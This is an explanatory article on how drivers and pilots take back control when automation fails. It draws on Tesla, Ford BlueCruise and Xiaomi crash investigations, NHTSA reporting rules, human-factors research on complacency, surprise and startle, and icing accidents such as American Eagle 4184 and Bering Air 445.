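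These drivers had no obstacle ahead to alert them. The loss of steering was easy to overlook because the cruise control was still on, and in a bend they might have had only about a second to react. NHTSA counted 111 such crashes among the 467 it considered relevant, including those from a second, less detailed analysis. It recorded no fatal crashes among the 111, compared with 13 among the 211 in which a Tesla hit something head-on.

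NHTSA attributed these accidental releases to the design as well as the drivers. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) describes a September update that lets Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" switch itself back on if it detects an accidental disengagement. Tesla hasn't published how often it expects this to happen, or how the car avoids overruling a driver who meant to take over.

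### Two Fords that never let go

A car can crash in much the same way even when the automation doesn't release control. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night, killing three people in total. Both Mach-Es were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways.

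| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact (km/h) | 120 | 117 |
| Speed limit (km/h) | 113 | 72 |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s, according to the car | Mostly on the central screen | On the windscreen |
| Car's assessment of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
| Car detected the stationary vehicle | No record | 0.4 s before impact |
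| Collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 s |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. BlueCruise alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds, but any glance back of at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could watch the road for only about 4 per cent of the time without triggering an alert. This driver glanced up three times in the last five seconds before the crash, for about one second in total, and the system rated him as attentive.

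In Philadelphia, the driver was apparently holding a phone above the steering wheel, in line with the road, so the camera registered her as looking ahead. She was also drunk, with a blood alcohol level the NTSB estimated at roughly twice the legal limit, and was driving 45 km/h over the speed limit through roadworks.

In two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, both drivers probably looked up after their cars alerted them, if only briefly, although Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* says that they ignored the warnings. Ford's alerts become more urgent until the driver looks up, and the data show no such escalation. The alerts were about where the drivers were looking, not about the stationary cars, which neither Ford is known to have detected at that point.

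Part of the reason is that Ford designed its cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph (105 km/h), for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. This avoids sudden braking when the sensors misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars. The owner's manual doesn't mention the cut-off. A driver who has often felt the car brake for stopped traffic at lower speeds could easily expect it to do the same at 120 km/h.

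Emergency braking is a separate system that acts only when the radar and camera together give it the highest level of confidence. In Philadelphia, the recorded confidence was zero, even when the stopped car was 15 metres away. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the collision avoidance systems could handle. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (quoted in Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Both statements can be true, because a system can work as its maker intended and still give no useful warning. NHTSA's own investigation of BlueCruise was still open in March 2026.

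The San Antonio driver had a clear line of sight for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. But at night it takes longer to tell that a car is stationary than to see it. The main clue is that it appears to grow, and the angle it fills in the driver's view widens at a rate of roughly:

**Rate of growth ≈ width × closing speed ÷ distance²**

Researchers often put the slowest growth that people can notice in the image of an approaching object at about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide and a closing speed of 33.4 metres per second, the image starts growing that fast at about 140 metres, 4.2 seconds before impact. Stopping at 7 metres per second squared takes the last 80 metres, so the driver would have had about 1.8 seconds to start braking. The Honda's hazard lights were probably flashing, which would have helped. A driver who reached the Honda shortly before the Ford avoided it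 with a quick lane change, so avoiding it was possible, but with much less time to react than 12 seconds suggests. NHTSA's visibility times for the Tesla crashes probably also overstate the time some drivers had to react.

Automatic braking can greatly reduce the risk of serious injury even when it starts so late that an alarm would achieve almost nothing. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it braked fully from 146 feet, or 1.3 seconds, away. According to crash data the NTSB cites, this would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

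### An alert a few seconds before a barrier

A crash in China is a clearer case of a warning that left too little time. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed its side of the road. According to a timeline Xiaomi published three days later, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about one second after that. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at roughly 97 km/h. Three people died.

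The driver responded faster than the averages from experiments but pressed the brake pedal only about a third of the way down, according to Xiaomi's data. People often brake with less than full force when they haven't yet understood what is in front of them. Even full braking might not have stopped the car in time. After a one-second delay, a car at that speed needs about 106 metres to stop, and the Xiaomi travelled between 60 and 120 metres from the alert to the barrier.

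After the alert, at least, this driver did what partial automation requires and still ran out of time. Someone watching the road might have seen the closure earlier, but Xiaomi's timeline doesn't show when it came into view. Xiaomi, which made the car, also had an interest in how people read the timeline.

### Why crashes count up to 30 seconds after the system is last on

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an inflated airbag or a vehicle that needed towing.

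Because the order's window includes the time just before impact, a crash still counts if the system released control half a second earlier or the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. The supposed trick of switching Autopilot off to keep a crash off the record therefore wouldn't work. The window also captures crashes in which the driver had resumed control but not yet settled into driving, which took up to 40 seconds in the Leeds simulator.

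The 30-second window includes some crashes that have nothing to do with the automation. A car at 108 km/h travels 900 metres in that time, and a driver who deliberately switched the system off may have since made an unrelated mistake. A report under this order is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the system caused the crash. NHTSA uses a 15-second window for the visibility investigation, so its count doesn't cover quite the same events as the general crash reports.

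### What the records leave out

A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, and it now has five days to do so after learning of them. Ford discovered the San Antonio crash after two weeks, when an employee saw the driver's post on an internet forum. It heard about the Philadelphia crash a month late, from the NTSB. Tesla receives data from its cars automatically, but mostly when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA found that airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record.

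Crash counts are an unreliable way to compare carmakers. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes, roughly 85 per cent of reports on partial automation. Ford filed 35 reports up to the end of 2025. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's drivers probably cover more distance with such systems than any other carmaker's. Tesla also collects data automatically, so it may learn of crashes that Ford would never hear about.

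According to Lambert, Tesla also has the description of the crash blacked out in 99.9 per cent of its reports, along with the software version and whether the system was meant to work on that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions. Tesla says the details are confidential business information.

The description might show whether the driver got an alert. Without the software version, outsiders cannot check whether a car that crashed in fog had the update that was supposed to help. Lambert matches the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, to local news about fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that an investigation of this kind identified three more deadly crashes in November. Such a match can show that the system was on, but it seldom shows what warnings the system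 gave the driver.

Crash data sometimes don't show whether or when a car warned its driver. US rules require the airbag computer's crash recorder to store certain data, but they don't require any record of what the automation detected or when it alerted the driver. In the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise computer saved nothing, possibly because it lost power. In the Philadelphia crash, it saved only the last two seconds before impact, too little for the NTSB to determine when a car ahead had swerved away and exposed the stopped vehicles. It also recorded that the system had requested a collision warning, but not whether the warning reached the driver. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record driver alerts and system faults in all new cars with partial automation.

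## Why do people handle rare failures worse than frequent ones?

Drivers whose cars hand back control every week know the sound of the takeover request and half expect it. When the request comes for the first time in three years, the driver may be thinking about something else, be out of practice, and lose several seconds working out what the sound means. Psychologists have studied four causes of this difference, with better evidence for some than for others: drifting attention, fading skill, surprise and startle.

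### Attention drifts when nothing goes wrong

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant rate were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

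People seem to stop checking a machine when other work competes for their attention and they have no reason to suspect it. A driver using a phone is in much the same position. Boredom alone can't explain this, because people who had only the monitoring to do caught the misses very efficiently, however the routine behaved.

The failures in this experiment weren't rare, though people often cite it as evidence about rare failures. Even at the better setting, the routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so a miss came every few minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a rarer failure by giving each person only one to find in half an hour. More people missed it when it happened in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Half an hour is still far shorter than the months a car's automation may work without trouble.

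Expectations also matter, even for people who have never seen a failure. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, simulated air traffic control with automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft and failed only once. The instructions told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be, and for some that figure changed during the session. Participants detected the failure better if it happened while they expected lower reliability. A car that warns of low sun ahead might therefore restore some of the driver's attention even if it has never failed in low sun, although the experiment did not test driving.

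The automation also reduced people's workload, but they reported feeling more disengaged and did no better at their remaining tasks, even though designers sometimes justify automation by the attention it frees for other things.

The evidence from cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed for both workload and glances away from the road.

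In all three laboratory experiments the failures were silent, so people had to notice them unaided. An alarm removes that task, but a driver whose attention has drifted still has to use the takeover buffer to find out what is in the next lane.

### Skill fades without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out a contradiction in leaving abnormal cases to a human operator. Operators keep their manual skill by using it, and automation takes away most of their chances to use it. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced when the automation fails. Yet taking over at that point demands more skill than routine operation, because something has gone wrong.

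Later tests of airline pilots support part of this argument. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with more recent manual practice, typically those who flew short-haul routes and so landed often, flew more accurately. Pilots were not assigned to routes at random, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying and instrument scanning skills mostly intact, even in those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

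The two results are compatible. A pilot can lose a little precision and still land safely, so a small decline in hand-flying may show up in careful measurements without mattering much. Failing to recognise a faulty instrument is more dangerous, and if the ability to recognise one fades, an extra hour of hand-flying practice won't restore it.

Most drivers still steer by hand every day, so they have had less chance than long-haul pilots to lose the skill. But they get very little practice at taking over in the middle of a manoeuvre that a machine began.

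### Surprise disrupts a practised response

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether airline pilots could use their emergency training when an emergency came without notice. Eighteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator faced a stall, an engine failure on take-off and wind shear (a sudden change of wind near the ground). The pilots responded appropriately and much like one another when these events came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly.

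Landman and colleagues (2017) tested how 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall. More of them departed from the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. The pilots knew the procedure, so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

Surprise slows people down because they interpret each new reading based on what they think is happening. When an event doesn't fit, they have to give up that explanation and find another. Until they do, they may interpret new information to fit the old explanation, as the Air France 447 pilot may have done when the aircraft began to shake. This can last for minutes, and it can start without a loud noise.

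Rare events tend to be surprising, but some are not. An annual emergency drill on a known date is rare and surprises nobody.

### Startle is brief but badly timed

A sudden loud noise makes people blink and tense their muscles within a fraction of a second, and it raises their heart rate. Psychologists found that volunteers startled this way were worse at precise movements for a few seconds. In some experiments, volunteers were worse at demanding mental tasks for up to about half a minute.

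*Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes a possible example of this in a cockpit. In 2011, a gust briefly pushed an Airbus A340 flying from Caracas to Paris to 87 per cent of the speed of sound, which set off a warning light and an overspeed alarm. The pilot monitoring the flight disconnected the autopilot and pulled back on the stick for six seconds, at one point moving it three-quarters of the way to its stop. He also banked the aircraft right and then left. He later said he didn't remember doing any of this.

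French investigators thought these inputs were probably reflexes. They had to infer this, because a flight recorder stores the movements of the stick but not the pilot's heart rate or muscle tension. Surprise can also produce a hasty, wrong input, so accident reports that blame "the startle effect" may be describing startle or surprise.

The startle reflex weakens when people hear the same sound repeatedly, so a rare alarm probably startles them more than a familiar one. Making a takeover request louder so that nobody misses it may also startle some drivers into worse first movements. A few seconds of clumsy movement need not matter at 35,000 feet if the pilot then steadies the aircraft, but they matter a great deal in a motorway bend, where the driver has to steer almost at once.

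### Can training prepare people for the unexpected?

After the Air France 447 crash, the BEA concluded that existing courses "do not promote and test the capacity to react to the unexpected" and asked European regulators to review the training. The exercises were repetitive and crews knew them well, according to the BEA passage that Jackman quotes. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed. This practice directly addresses lost skill, but it helps less with surprise if pilots know which exercise comes next.

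Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two small groups of pilots on the same control problems in a simulator. One group practiced the problems in a fixed, announced form, while the other practiced them in varied forms without knowing what was coming. The second group did better in a later test with a surprise problem.

A different approach is to teach pilots a short mental routine for recovering their composure. Landman and colleagues (2020) tested a routine with four steps: calm down, observe, outline the problem and lead. Pilots who used it made better decisions but handled the most urgent actions less well. This is a serious drawback when a hand-back leaves little time to react. A pilot in cruise has time for the four steps, but a driver drifting out of a lane has to steer before doing anything else.

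These trials were small, and the pilots took the test soon after training. The results suggest that varied practice prepares pilots better than fixed drills, but they don't show how much of the benefit would remain when a real autopilot disconnects two years later. Car owners seldom get either kind of training.

### The second takeover is easier

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about a second faster on their second attempt. Similarly, in other experiments with automation, people often miss the first failure and then detect later ones better. From one takeover, a driver learns what the request sounds like, how the car responds, and that the automation can fail.

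Many experiments underestimate how long drivers take to respond to a first failure because they average it with later, faster takeovers. Suppose a driver takes 3.5 seconds for the first takeover and 2.5 seconds for each of the next five. The average is 2.7 seconds, 0.8 seconds shorter than the first takeover. At 108 km/h, the car travels about 25 metres in those 0.8 seconds. For an owner whose car fails once in several years, every takeover may be more like the first.

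Researchers usually deal with practice by varying the order of the conditions between participants. If half the drivers get the loud alarm first and half get the quiet one, practice doesn't bias the comparison between the alarms. But most of the measured responses still come from practised drivers, so the average response time is too short for both alarms.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of how drivers steer when automation fails without an alarm, explains why rare failures are hard to study. Researchers need repeated measurements to tell typical behaviour from chance, but people who meet the same few failures repeatedly may become highly practised at them. The experiment varied how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, which made the failures harder to predict but did not make them rare.

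The clean way to study rare failures is to give each participant only one, which is expensive because it requires many participants. Suppose 20 per cent of drivers miss a failure with one design and 30 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 people in each group, or 580 in all. Most takeover experiments have a few dozen participants.

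### Does more automation make recovery worse?

A related dispute concerns how much the automation does, which researchers call the degree of automation. The degree is low in a system that only displays information, higher in one that recommends an action, and higher still in one that also carries out the action. The "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder, is the claim that a higher degree improves routine performance but makes a failure worse.

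Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this claim with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that members of the group published in 2014. Because few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, the analysis used only the order of the results. It measured how well the ranking by degree of automation matched the ranking by performance:

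**Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs**

Suppose an experiment compares three systems. If recovery gets worse with each increase in automation, the more automated system has the worse recovery in all three pairs, and tau is −1. If the more automated system has the better recovery in one pair, tau is −0.33.

| | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
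| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine work and, less strongly, with worse recovery. Recovery worsened with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only inform the operator with systems that also choose or perform the action, where tau for recovery was −0.90. The meta-analysis concluded that there is a critical boundary between these two kinds of system and recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions.

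That recommendation may be sensible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured manual recovery. In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Since tau uses only ranks, a value of −1 could mean that people recovered half a second later or that half of them didn't recover at all.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power crews in a full control-room simulator. The crews followed procedures by hand or with a computer system that did increasing amounts of the work. With more automation, they handled failures no worse and their measured awareness of the situation improved, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that both would get worse.

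Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The main one was that a valve in the plant failed, not the automation, which kept working and could have helped the crew respond. The experiment also had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. To test awareness, the researchers asked crews which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews themselves reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased.

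The small number of crews is a weakness. A simple comparison of two systems across eight crews has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation between crews. Most effects in psychology are smaller. The objection about the valve is also fair, but it depends on a narrow definition of failure. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autothrottle responded to a height reading of −8 feet as its designers intended, but the result was still a failure.

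Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The argument resumed in 2024, when a journal published fifteen commentaries on what counts as an automation failure. Critics of the nuclear experiment added that every scenario involved a faulty valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. Several commentators agreed that laboratory failures are too uniform. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found that only two simulated a fault in the systems that support the automation, such as a sensor sending it false data. Research on takeovers has therefore hardly tested the kind of failure that brought down Turkish Airlines 1951 and the two 737 MAX aircraft.

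A 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control, which exposed 192 people to a single failure, complicates the lumberjack effect further. A simple aid highlighted aircraft on conflicting paths and left people to separate them, while a more advanced one resolved the conflicts itself. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the simple aid, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that people cope worse when the more advanced aid fails. People with the simple aid had apparently come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look.

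The simple aid was useful as a backup. When people had both aids and only the advanced one failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the advanced aid. When both aids failed, more people missed the problem than in the group with only the advanced aid. How well people handle a failure seems to depend on whether they still have a reliable cue afterward, and the degree of automation is at best a rough guide to that.

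None of this research directly tests whether people handle failures worse when they are rare. Products with more automation may also fail less often, but the lumberjack experiments compared how people coped once a failure had happened. They didn't compare a system that fails weekly with one that fails every ten years.

### Are rare failures more dangerous overall?

Even if people handle a rare failure worse, it doesn't follow that a system with rare failures is more dangerous. The risk depends on two numbers:

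**Badly handled failures per hour = failures per hour × chance that a person handles a failure badly**

The figures below are invented, but they show how the result can go either way.

| Hours between failures | Share handled badly | Badly handled failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | All of them | 1 |

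The system in the second row fails a hundredth as often as the one in the first but is twice as dangerous, because people are 200 times as likely to handle each failure badly. If they were only ten times as likely to do so, as in the fourth row, the risk would be a tenth of the first system's. Making failures rarer reduces the total risk as long as the chance of handling each one badly rises by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls.

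The last row shows the limit of the argument against rare failures. The first system produces one badly handled failure per million hours, so a system that fails less often than that must be safer, even if nobody ever recovers. Making failures rarer can therefore increase the risk only if they still happen more than once per million hours.

Whether making failures rarer reduces the risk also depends on how well people handle frequent ones. If they handle 2 per cent of those badly, the share can grow at most fiftyfold, to 100 per cent, so making failures a hundred times rarer is bound to reduce the risk. In the simulated city where Wang and colleagues tested their displays, drivers failed to take over in about 15 per cent of the silent failures, a share that can grow less than sevenfold. If a real system performed that badly, its makers could safely assume that a tenfold cut in failures would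 help.

The danger of rare failures is most plausible where people now recover almost every time, as an attentive driver may when the steering support cuts out on a familiar road. Experiments are far too small to measure success rates that high.

### Rarer failures may also be harder ones

People can appear to get worse at handling failures even if the people themselves haven't changed. Suppose a system fails 10,000 times in a million hours. Of these failures, 9,900 are easy to handle, such as a hand-back on an empty, straight road, and drivers always cope. The other 100 happen in fog at high speed, and drivers handle one of them badly. Overall, they handle 1 failure in 10,000 badly.

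Engineers then eliminate all the easy failures. Drivers still handle one of the 100 hard ones badly, so the share handled badly rises to 1 in 100, even though drivers cope with fog exactly as well as before. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had become complacent or lost their skill. In practice, drivers may also lose some skill, since removing the easy failures removes the practice they gave.

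People can practise taking over without a real failure. Keeping a system unreliable so that they stay alert isn't worth it, because each additional failure brings its own risk. A car could occasionally ask its driver to take over on a clear, straight road while the automation is still working. This would teach the driver what the signal means and how a takeover feels, but probably not how to recognise a sensor fault. Drivers might also learn that most requests are harmless.

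### No field data settle the question

To settle this with field data, researchers would need to know, for several systems, how often each one fails, how many hours people use it, and what share of its failures people handle badly. They would also need to compare failures of similar difficulty, because of the effect just described.

Gawron's 2019 list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation includes about 15 in which crews had lost track of what was happening. This shows that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but accident records like this one leave out flights on which a crew in the same state recovered. The BEA's 13 comparison flights all landed safely, so they leave out the bad outcomes.

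Fatal accidents per flight have fallen a great deal since the 1960s, while cockpits have become much more automated, so it is hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. The decline doesn't show how much worse pilots became at handling the remaining failures, because engines, weather radar, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

For cars, NHTSA's crash reports don't count the sensor failures that drivers handled safely. Wang and Zhou's recordings of everyday takeovers include safe ones, but drivers initiated most of them. Carmakers are in the best position to test whether rarity itself harms recovery. Their cars could log every release the system starts, the time since the driver's last one, and whether hard braking, a lane departure or a crash followed. If drivers who had gone a year without a release did much worse than drivers who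 had one the week before, on similar roads and in similar weather, that would be strong evidence that rarity does harm recovery. No carmaker is known to have published such a comparison.

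## Is a gradual handover safer than an abrupt one?

The word "gradual" can describe the failure, the warning or the transfer of control. A failure is gradual if conditions worsen slowly, as when fog thickens over several minutes. A warning is gradual if it reaches the person well before the automation disengages. A transfer is gradual if the automation gives up control in steps, for example by steering with less and less force.

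A handover can be gradual because the failure develops slowly, because the driver is warned early, or because control passes in steps, and one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, a car can drive through thickening fog for ten minutes and then release the steering in an instant. The driver may still get ten seconds' notice after a camera fails in a millisecond, if the car has other sensors. The evidence is strongest for early warnings. A slow failure helps only if somebody detects it in time, and passing control over in steps has drawbacks.

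### Ice builds up slowly, but the autopilot lets go at once

Ice on a wing can make an aircraft harder to hold level. A pilot flying by hand may feel the controls getting heavier, but an autopilot makes the corrections itself, so the crew may feel nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects.

Suppose a plane is flying through icy cloud, and the force needed to keep its wings level grows from zero by 2 pounds a minute. If the autopilot disconnects at 30 pounds, the pilot suddenly has to apply that much force after 15 minutes in which nothing seemed wrong. If the autopilot had alerted the crew when the force reached 10 pounds, they would have had 10 minutes to leave the cloud before it disconnected.

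The best-known example is American Eagle flight 4184, though it fits this description only in part. On 31 October 1994, the ATR 72 propeller airliner was circling at 10,000 feet in freezing drizzle while it waited to land in Chicago. The ATR clears ice from the front edges of its wings with rubber boots that inflate and crack it off. Large drops of very cold water froze behind the boots into a ridge that the boots couldn't remove. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the crew had switched on the de-icing system about 16 minutes before they lost control, but they couldn't detect the ridge.

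ATR pilots move the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, with their own strength. The passing air normally pushes the ailerons back towards the middle, but behind a ridge of ice it can break away from the wing and pull an aileron further out. On Flight 4184, this happened as the angle of attack rose past 5 degrees, shortly after the crew retracted the flaps. The ailerons began to move, and about half a second later they swung to more than 13 degrees and the autopilot disconnected.

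The aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right within several seconds. It began to roll back when the angle of attack fell, but then the angle rose past 5 degrees again and the aircraft rolled over. Eighteen seconds after the ailerons first moved, it was passing 4,900 feet with its nose 73 degrees down. All 68 people on board died.

Keeping the wings level would have taken 60 pounds of force on the control wheel. The NTSB found that this force was within the legal limit, but that a crew who encountered it suddenly, without warning or training, would most likely be unable to recover in time.

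It is less certain that the autopilot had been hiding a growing force on the wheel, because the ailerons on Flight 4184 began to move only half a second before it disconnected. A pilot flying by hand might have felt some earlier change in the wheel, but would probably still have met most of the 60 pounds at once. In a letter written soon after the crash, the NTSB argued that using the autopilot can mask the start of this kind of instability. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that the board had recommended ever since that the FAA ban autopilots in icing conditions. The FAA prohibited their use on aircraft with similar controls when crews can see signs of severe icing.

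Investigators also disagreed about whether the crew had been given a general warning of the danger. The French BEA argued that the airline and its pilots already knew that severe icing could make the autopilot disconnect and the aircraft roll, while the NTSB concluded that the crew had no reason to expect it. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) attributed the accident partly to the manufacturer not telling operators enough, but the board removed that from its probable cause statement in 2002. Even if the BEA was right, pilots can't tell from a general warning in a manual that a ridge is forming on their own wing.

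### What the autopilot hid on Bering Air 445

On 6 February 2025, a Bering Air Cessna Caravan crashed on sea ice near Nome, Alaska, killing the pilot and nine passengers. The aircraft had flown through severe icing on autopilot. NTSB's *In-Flight Loss of Control and Impact with Pack Ice* (2026) found that the autopilot had made a loss of speed less obvious, but had not hidden a build-up of ice. The ice protection system, which pumps fluid through porous panels on the front edges of the wings, had prevented any significant build-up there.

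Nome airport had closed its runways for de-icing, and a controller suggested that the pilot slow down. During the descent, he reduced power at 126 knots. The autopilot levelled off at 4,000 feet but did not control the engine. As the speed fell, it held altitude by raising the nose from nearly level to about 9 degrees, much as the autopilot on Turkish Airlines 1951 had done. At 99 knots, a low-speed alarm went off and disconnected the autopilot.

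The aircraft stalled 11 seconds later. The pilot needed to lower the nose, but the data suggest he raised it further. The NTSB thought managing the ice protection and the approach had probably distracted him from the speed. The aircraft was also 991 pounds over its weight limit for icing conditions, which raised its stall speed in level flight from 78 knots to about 84. The alarm therefore left him a margin of about 15 knots instead of 21.

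| | American Eagle 4184 | Bering Air 445 |
|---|---|---|
| What got worse slowly | Ice behind the boots, over many minutes | Speed, for 79 seconds after the power reduction |
| What the autopilot did | Kept flying the descent | Held altitude by raising the nose |
| Why it disconnected | The ailerons moved suddenly | The speed fell to 99 knots |
| Notice before it disconnected | None | None |
| Time from disconnection to loss of control | Almost none | 11 seconds to the stall |

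An earlier alarm could have helped the Bering Air pilot. In the NTSB's timeline, the speed fell from 118 to 99 knots in the 11 to 15 seconds after the aircraft levelled off, although the board's analysis puts that period at about 30 seconds. At the timeline's rate, an alarm at 110 knots would have sounded six to nine seconds sooner, while the autopilot was still flying. But the pilot had let the speed fall to about 110 knots four minutes earlier and recovered without trouble. The alarm might have sounded then too, and he might have taken the second one less seriously.

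Pilots can also briefly switch off the autopilot to check for problems it is masking. The NTSB listed a pilot's failure to do this every ten minutes as a contributing factor in a 2021 accident involving another Cessna 208. Such a check could reveal ice that builds up over a quarter of an hour, but it would probably have missed the Bering Air pilot's loss of speed, which took little more than a minute.

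### Making the release smooth

Chemical plants and power stations regularly pass control between computers and operators, and their engineers have a method for making the change smooth. Suppose a computer keeps a tank at the right temperature by holding a steam valve 62 per cent open, but the manual setting is still at 40 per cent from last week. If the operator switches to manual, the valve jumps to 40 per cent and the tank starts to cool.

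*Bumpless transfer* prevents the jump by making the manual setting follow the automatic one until the switch:

**Manual command at release = last automatic command**

When the computer hands over control, the valve stays at 62 per cent, and the operator adjusts it from there. The valve can also hold its position when the computer takes control back. Many controllers calculate their command as a gain multiplied by the current error, plus a correction built up over time. If the operator has set the valve to 62 per cent, the gain is 2 and the error is 3 degrees, the computer starts with a built-up correction of 56, because 2 × 3 + 56 = 62.

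An autopilot that leaves the aircraft in trim has a similar effect. Pilots can also do part of the matching by hand. After the American Eagle crash, the FAA told crews in severe icing to hold the control wheel firmly while they disengaged the autopilot, so that they could take over any force it had been applying.

A handover that matches the automation's last command helps only if that command was right. On the Bering Air flight, the heading changed by only about 10 degrees when the autopilot disconnected, so the release was fairly smooth, but the nose was already too high and the speed was falling. On Turkish Airlines 1951, a bumpless transfer from the autothrottle would have left the engines at idle. After a sensor fault, a small jolt may even be useful if it makes the person notice a change.

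Drivers also need the car to respond as they expect. In a 2016 experiment at Stanford University, Russell and colleagues had 22 people take over a real car on a test track and change lanes. When the researchers had changed how far the wheels turned for a given movement of the steering wheel, people steered differently at first, even though they knew about the change. A driver who takes over in heavy rain after an hour of automated driving on a dry road may have a similar problem.

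### Fading the steering out

A car can reduce its steering force over several seconds instead of dropping it all at once. Consider the 1,000-metre bend again, with a car at 120 km/h and 0.9 metres to spare beside it. The car needs a sideways acceleration *a* of 1.1 metres per second squared to follow the bend. If this acceleration fades steadily to zero over *T* seconds and the driver does nothing, the car crosses the spare width *d* in:

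**Time to the edge of the lane ≈ ∛(6dT ÷ a)**

The formula holds during the fade. The table compares a fade with an abrupt handover, in which the car steers at full strength for the same period and then suddenly stops steering.

| Length of the fade or of full steering (s) | Time to the lane edge with a fade (s) | Time to the lane edge with full steering, then a sudden release (s) |
|---|---|---|
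| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 11.3 |

A fade is a poor substitute for continued steering when the driver doesn't respond. Even a ten-second fade gives that driver less than four seconds to react, because the car starts to drift long before the fade ends. A fade is more useful to a driver whose hands are already on the wheel, who can feel the force weaken and replace it. It is probably safest to keep steering at full strength until the driver has taken hold of the wheel and only then fade, though this may not be possible if the car can no longer detect the lane.

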